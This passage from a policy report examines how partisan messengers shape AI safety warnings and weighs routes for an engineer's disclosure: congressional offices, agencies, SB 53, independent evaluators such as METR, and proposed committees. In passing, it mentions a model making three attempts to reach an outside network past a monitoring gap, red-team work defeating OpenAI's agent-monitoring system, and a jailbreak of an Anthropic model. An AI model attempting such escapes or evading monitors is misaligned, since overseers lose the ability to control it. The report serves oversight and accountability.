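| Rumour only | 46% | 43% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 69% | 58% | 48% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 60% | 53% | 37% |

The Republican's statement worked best among both Republicans and Democrats, as expected from Calvert's reasoning. But the gap between 69 and 60 per cent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147), and in the full sample the gap was only 58 to 54 per cent. A week later, people who had read the Republican's correction were about as likely to reject the rumour as people who had read nothing.

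A correction can also change what people believe without increasing their support for a policy. People who read the Democrat's correction were more likely to reject the rumour than those who had read only the rumour, but they were, if anything, less likely to support the law. The evidence is stronger that support was higher among people who read the Republican's version than among those who read the Democrat's (48 versus 37 per cent, p = 0.027). A Democrat who publicises the engineer's logs could likewise convince people that the monitor was off while making some of them less willing to do anything about it.

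Cohen found a similar pattern by accident. When Republicans were the backers, both liberal and conservative students rated the generous welfare plan higher than the harsh one, 4.94 to 3.70. When Democrats were the backers, students rated the harsh plan somewhat higher. An unexpected endorsement seems to have made a plan look more reasonable.

The effect is less certain outside a survey. In October 2021, researchers spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump speaking favourably about COVID-19 vaccines on Fox News. *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023) estimates that the campaign led to 103 more vaccinations in the average county that received it, or about 104,000 in total. That would be roughly a dollar per vaccination, but the evidence that the advertisements had any effect was weak (a one-tailed p-value of 0.097). In the October 2020 survey, Trump's endorsement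 had made people less willing to get vaccinated. Democrats may have thought then that he wanted a vaccine approved before the election, in which case they would not have seen his endorsement as going against his interests.

A legislator's party is a poor guide to how surprising their warning about AI would be. Hawley and Ernst are both Republicans, but Hawley has attacked technology companies for years, while Ernst emphasised the uses of AI at Hawley's hearing. A warning from Ernst would probably be more surprising, and so more informative. The legislator's relationship with the company matters too, because a senator who usually defends one AI company may be delighted to attack its rival.

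### Can people judge the evidence without trusting the messenger?

The best answer to the worry about partisan messengers is that people can check a technical safety claim. They can read a dated settings file or repeat a test without trusting the senator or the engineer who raised the warning. If the evidence is good enough, the claim doesn't depend on the senator's credibility.

Suppose an independent laboratory can run the test on which the senator's warning was based. The test gives an alarming result with probability 0.90 if the model is dangerous and 0.10 if it is safe. A voter who initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the model is dangerous should raise that estimate to (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10), or about 69 per cent, after an alarming result, and lower it to about 3 per cent after a reassuring one. It no longer matters whether the critic or the ally first publicised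 the warning, because either senator's opinion was only evidence about the test's result.

This works only if the voter can see all the results, since an office can mislead her by showing her some genuine results and leaving out others. Someone outside the company must also be able to do the checking, which is often impossible with AI.

If the evidence is secret, the public has to rely on a description of it. Voters then have to guess again what the critic and the ally would each have said if the logs had been harmless.

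If only the company can run the test, outsiders depend on its cooperation, as METR and Redwood did when they examined the Hugging Face breach. Their findings were still far more useful than a politician's opinion, but nobody without access could repeat the work. The company may also have changed the model since the engineer's test, in which case an outsider's reassuring result might mean only that the company fixed the problem.

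Some disputes would remain even if everyone could run the test. Experts might accept everything in the engineer's logs and still disagree about whether the company was reckless or the model was too dangerous to release. The more judgement a claim requires, the more the messenger's reputation can affect how people judge it.

#### Who would do the checking?

Few members of the public will read the logs themselves, so most have to trust somebody who has. Verification therefore replaces trust in the senator with trust in the checker, which is an improvement if people in both parties respect the checker. If the checker has endorsed a candidate, as *Nature* did, many people may reject its findings or never ask for them.

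Other legislators have staff who can call an expert, and the events of 2026 are mildly encouraging about how they use shared evidence. Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all relied on METR's report even though the other party was citing it too. But they were all criticising OpenAI, so none had a reason to reject the findings. A stricter test would be a verified warning that embarrassed a legislator's own side. In the Ukraine case, the release of the call memorandum established much of what Trump had said, but the parties still disagreed about what to do.

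Technical experts are the most likely to judge the claim separately from the politician, because they know what an adequate log looks like and can notice missing runs or unusual test conditions. They can still be biased, since some work for AI companies or compete with them, and the students in Cohen's study who considered themselves knowledgeable followed their party as closely as anyone. Those students, however, were judging a welfare plan, on which values legitimately differ. If an expert misreads a log, another expert with the same log can correct the mistake, but neither can do much better than guess if the company refuses to release it.

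## Which ways of delivering a warning reduce the partisan risk?

An insider can reduce the partisan risk by choosing who gets the file, and in what form, before any politician speaks. The engineer who found the monitoring gap has at least six options. In Congress, she could go to one member, to a committee's chair and ranking member together, or to two offices from different parties. Outside Congress, she could go to a federal agency, to the California authorities under the state's AI safety law (SB 53), or to an independent evaluator that tests AI systems and their safeguards.

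### Six routes compared

Nobody has measured how AI warnings fare on these routes, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Route | Speed | Power to act | Confidentiality | Technical skill | Partisan risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | Days, if the office is interested | Letters and publicity | Depends mostly on the office's good faith | Usually low | High |
| Chair and ranking member together | Weeks or longer | Subpoenas and hearings | Weaker, because more staff see the file | Moderate | Lower, if the chair really shares control |
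| Two offices from different parties | Days or weeks | Two sets of letters and publicity | Weaker, because either office can leak | Usually low | Lower, if the offices want different things |
| Federal agency | Days to years | Potentially great, but the agency may have no rule to enforce | Varies with the agency and the law | Varies widely | Moderate to high, because the president appoints its leaders |
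| California authority under SB 53 | Unclear, because the law is new | Can enforce state law | Probably better than a congressional office | Unclear | Moderate |
| Independent evaluator | Weeks, if it already has access | None beyond advice and publication | Depends on its agreement with the company | High | Low at first |

A warning taken jointly to a committee's chair and ranking member reaches two people with unequal power. On the House Oversight and Judiciary committees, the chair need only consult the ranking member before issuing a subpoena, according to a law firm's analysis cited in The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). The chair can also shut out colleagues. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained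 that its Republican chair had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and top lawyer. An engineer who chooses a joint approach should therefore give the file to both leaders herself.

The California route has a high threshold. SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk could involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The engineer's logs show three attempts to reach an outside network and no harm, so she would have to argue that the same fault could lead to a catastrophe. She would also still be dealing with an elected politician, because California's attorney general enforces the law.

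### Two-party delivery

In two-party delivery, the insider gives the same complete file to a Republican and a Democratic office at the same time. The theoretical case for it comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986), which models a decision-maker who depends on people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold evidence, but they can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever she sees.

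A decision-maker may need only one biased source if she is shrewd and knows what the source could have shown her. She assumes that anything left out is unfavourable to the source's case, so the source gains nothing by hiding it. Voters rarely know what was in an engineer's file, so they can't reason this way.

Rival sources can inform even a naive decision-maker. If the public is about to draw a mistaken conclusion from the pages it has seen, an office that prefers the conclusion supported by the full file gains by publishing the missing pages. The public can therefore stay mistaken only if neither office wants to correct it.

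In the earlier example of eight tests, all the results together support a 33 per cent chance of danger. If one office publishes only the three alarming results, a naive reader will put the chance at 89 per cent. If a rival office that wants to calm the public then publishes the five reassuring results, the reader's estimate falls back to 33 per cent, because the two offices have together released all eight.

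The result changes if the offices want similar things:

- If both want to alarm the public, neither publishes the reassuring results, and the reader stays at 89 per cent.
- If both want to protect the company, they may publish only the five reassuring results, which takes the reader to about 6 per cent. They may also publish nothing, which leaves the reader at the original 50 per cent.
- If one wants the public as frightened as possible and the other wants it moderately worried, the second office can publish three of the reassuring results and stop. The reader ends at 60 per cent, still well above the correct figure.

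So besides disagreeing, the two offices must have opposite incentives, with one gaining from making the public more worried than the evidence justifies and the other from making it less worried.

#### Do the parties have opposite interests in AI?

A Republican and a Democrat may both dislike the company. In 2026, Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all overstated the danger shown by some of the evidence, and none corrected the others. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes the nearest case to joint use of the same evidence, a 15 September letter from seven House Democrats and three House Republicans to the leaders of both parties. The ten members cited METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face breach and asked for legislation on oversight, security and transparency. The letter shows that members of both parties can accept the same technical findings.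 But all ten wanted new safeguards, so none had much reason to look for evidence that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

Both offices may instead want to protect the industry. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*, an article from the left-leaning site Truthout, reports that the five Democrats on their party's House AI commission had received outsized support from AI-linked political funds, executives and investors. It cites a review of campaign records by The Lever. One of those funds, Leading the Future, endorsed commission member Josh Gottheimer and spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. However, two of the five commissioners, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, signed the September letter, so the money evidently did not stop them from asking for safeguards.

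A memo from the office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, shows more directly how a party might weigh a donor's interests. A staffer had built an AI program that tracked Democrats' posts and drafted advice. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the program's memo recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon's concerns because of the company's donations to Democrats. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) attributes these details to The Washington Sun. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program and never used its material, so the memo is not evidence of what he decided.

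Party is therefore a poor guide to which offices will check each other. The engineer would do better to take her warning to both a regular critic and a regular defender of her company, although the defender is the one most likely to tell the company about her.

The company can correct a release that is unfair to it, so the engineer most needs a second office that is willing to publish the damaging pages if the first office withholds them.

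#### Can each office verify the file?

The model's other two conditions hold only in part. Two offices can confirm that they have identical copies, but neither can easily confirm that a log is genuine or that the engineer has read it correctly. A defender of the company can call the test unrealistic, and most voters will have no way to judge whether that's true. Each office also has only what the engineer could lawfully give it. If a reassuring test result is still on the company's computers, then even with two-party delivery, the offices will see it only if the company chooses to release it.

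Simultaneous delivery does allow a quick reply to a misleading excerpt. An office that already has the engineer's unclassified file can respond the same afternoon, whereas the reply to the Nunes memo took three weeks.

### Which conditions can an office ignore?

The engineer can take several precautions before she hands anything over. They differ in how far they depend on the office's cooperation.

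A complete index is a numbered list of every item in the file, with dates and one-line descriptions. It should include the items that weaken her case, such as the repair memo and the full count of 200 recorded runs. If both offices have the index, either can point out that a release omitted item 14, even if item 14 is too sensitive to publish. If one office declines to publish the index, the other copies still exist. She can also add a digital fingerprint for each document, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if anyone edits it.

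The second precaution is a one-page technical summary, which she has approved and which would state both what she found and what she does not know. This mainly prevents honest mistakes. An approved sentence might have kept Blumenthal's staff from calling Astra "more prone to deception", but a senator who prefers the stronger wording can still use it.

She can also ask the office to promise in writing to consult her before release, publish no alarming number without the total, and give the other party's office a day's notice. The office can ignore these conditions, and if a member broke one in a floor speech, the Speech or Debate Clause would probably defeat any lawsuit. The main exception is her name, which the House's confidentiality rule covers. Written conditions are still worth having because they prevent misunderstandings, and a member who breaks them will find it harder to win the next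 source's trust.

A lawyer gives her more control because the lawyer works for her. The lawyer can approach both offices without naming her, find out what each will promise, and keep a complete copy of the file. If an office publishes a misleading excerpt, the lawyer can say so publicly while she remains anonymous. But releasing the missing page may expose her to a claim from her employer.

The engineer can give both offices the index and the summary first, and hand over the documents only when both have agreed to her terms, since an office can't misuse a document it hasn't received. After that, her influence depends largely on the other people who hold copies.

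She can also ask the offices to have the claim checked before they publicise it, which would catch a misread log before her reputation depended on the claim. But an impatient office can skip this step.

### Independent evaluators inside AI companies

An evaluator with access to the company can check things that a congressional aide cannot. METR and Redwood gained more of this access in 2026, but the terms still gave the companies considerable control.

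In the review for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could withdraw partway through for any reason, and could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR says it disclosed a redaction only when it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers, who had to trust its judgement about which omissions mattered. METR showed companies a draft a week before the planned publication date to give them notice, not to seek their approval.

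Anthropic agreed to broader access in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

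Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic's arrangement has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though one person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

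OpenAI ran a smaller exercise. METR reported on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The work is close to the engineer's subject, and a senator's staff could not have done it. According to Hindustan Times, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

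An insider's position depends on what her company allows her to tell the evaluator. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except for excluded categories such as architecture. If the engineer works there, she could probably report the monitoring gap to METR as part of her job. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and that former colleagues had since become afraid to talk to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an OpenAI employee would be wise to get permission in writing.

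Keeping model architecture from an evaluator that can see everything else could matter a great deal, because the dismissed researchers had worried that new architectures would make models' reasoning harder for people to monitor. The evaluator might notice that the reasoning had become harder to monitor without learning why. Anthropic has a legitimate reason for the limit, since it fears that architectural secrets would leak.

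It is also difficult to keep evaluators independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But companies choose their evaluators and control their access, so an evaluator may avoid disputes with a company for fear of losing access. METR has so far kept the respect of both parties in Congress, but that could change if its findings help one party in a campaign.

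An evaluator cannot order a company to repair a monitor or stop using a model. It may help most in a partisan dispute by publishing a finding that two rival offices can both cite.

### The export controls of June 2026

A federal agency may have power an evaluator lacks, but the president's appointees decide how to use it. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models show that the executive branch can act quickly on a technical warning, and that its response may be very different from what an engineer would want.

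In early June Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review. About two weeks later, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily, but Amodei refused, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing them. After the controls took effect, Anthropic removed both models from public use worldwide because it could not identify and block foreign users in real time, Lau and colleagues report.

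Four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the legal basis of the controls and a date for restoring access. Trahan complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use new models. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, also criticized the approval requirements, saying they "change constantly and are always a secret". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had a professional interest in the matter.

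White House officials initially wanted Anthropic to guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of its most advanced models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of talks, the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories on 26 June. It withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak. Congressional objections may have helped get the controls lifted, but so may the repair and the negotiations.

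The administration may not have acted for partisan reasons. It was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's models, which gave critics a reason to suspect a grudge. But later that month it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations, which suggests a wider concern about powerful models. Whatever the motive, a warning about one way round one model's safeguards led to the worldwide withdrawal of two models. Jassy could also reach a cabinet secretary, which few engineers can do.

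The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a more natural recipient for test results. In June 2026 it still had no authorisation from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Lutnick, who renamed it in 2025, also ran the department that imposed the export controls. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would establish the centre in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years. That would make the centre harder for a later administration to close, but its director would still serve under a political appointee.

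### The new House caucus and the proposed AI committees

Congress could reduce the risk by creating a body in which both parties examine the same evidence. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on 19 November 2026, is a partial example. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer co-chair it with Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026), seven of the 26 other founding members were Republicans, even though the White House opposed regulating AI.

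The caucus plans to bring developers, experts and officials together to brief members after serious incidents, and to connect offices with outside experts, according to Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026). These aims address the lack of technical skill in personal offices. They do not include receiving whistleblower disclosures, and a caucus cannot subpoena a company. The engineer may find it most useful as a list of Republicans and Democrats who already work together on AI safety.

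However, members who cooperate easily may be less likely to correct each other. The caucus includes Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI development, and Obernolte, who has backed lighter national rules. These two might check each other's claims better than the caucus's three chairs, whose launch statements were very similar. A joint statement by the chairs would probably persuade more voters, because it would not carry only one party's label.

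An AI committee could have subpoena power, but Congress had not created one by early December. The two main versions are a select committee, which would belong to one chamber, and a joint committee, which would include members of both. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the Senate's leaders for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September, and his colleague Ben Ray Luján did the same on 24 September. Luján's letter did not specify the committee's membership or detailed jurisdiction (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

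After the election, Senator John Hickenlooper revived the proposal in a letter to the two Democrats competing to become majority leader. Hickenlooper (2026) wrote that a select committee could help the Senate keep pace with AI while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust to act in their best interests". Some party advocacy was natural in a letter to fellow Democrats, but a committee that a party creates partly to improve its image could have the same motive for selecting evidence that a single member has.

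Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* that Van Hollen, one of the two candidates, proposed a bipartisan joint committee. He said it would complement existing committees rather than take over their legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. On 1 December he lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12, a count that WPXI's *The Latest* attributes to people familiar with the secret ballot. Schumer had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

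Committee leaders of both parties have reasons to resist a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ron Wyden, the incoming Democratic chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. In the House, Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel, but some incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against one in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

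If Congress creates a committee, the partisan risk will depend more on its rules than on whether it is called bipartisan. The risk would stay much the same if the chair could issue subpoenas alone and withhold the results. Equal numbers of members from each party, shared staff and equal access to every document would reduce the risk, but they would also make the committee easier to block.

### What does bipartisan handling cost?

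Joint action can take longer because two offices have to agree on every sentence, but Ogles and Ramirez sent their joint letter to OpenAI ten days before Casar sent his. They compromised on how forceful the letter was.

Bringing in more people also makes a leak more likely. If each aide who sees the file has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the engineer's name, the risk is about 6 per cent for an office with three aides, 11 per cent for two such offices, and 18 per cent for a committee with ten aides. When two offices have the file, each can blame the other, which makes a leak harder to trace and probably more tempting.

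An engineer whose evidence goes into a closed bipartisan meeting may never learn whether anyone understood it. In 2023 Schumer sought bipartisan agreement on AI through nine closed meetings between senators, technology executives and other guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object that the Senate released no comprehensive record, so outsiders could not assess the claims made there. They also argue that secrecy helped to stall later bills, but this is hard to prove. They had opposed the meetings at the time, and Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

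The most serious drawback of joint handling is that either office can veto publication. Suppose each of two offices is 70 per cent likely to want to publish the warning, and they decide independently. If both must agree, the chance of publication is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. If either can publish alone, it is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91 per cent. Joint handling by a chair and a ranking member is closer to the case where both must agree, and delivery to separate offices in both parties is closer to the case where either can publish alone.

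The engineer could ask the two offices to seek a joint release, and tell both at the outset that either may publish alone after 30 days. The deadline would prevent one office from burying the file by delaying, but an office that wants to protect her employer could use the 30 days to warn it.
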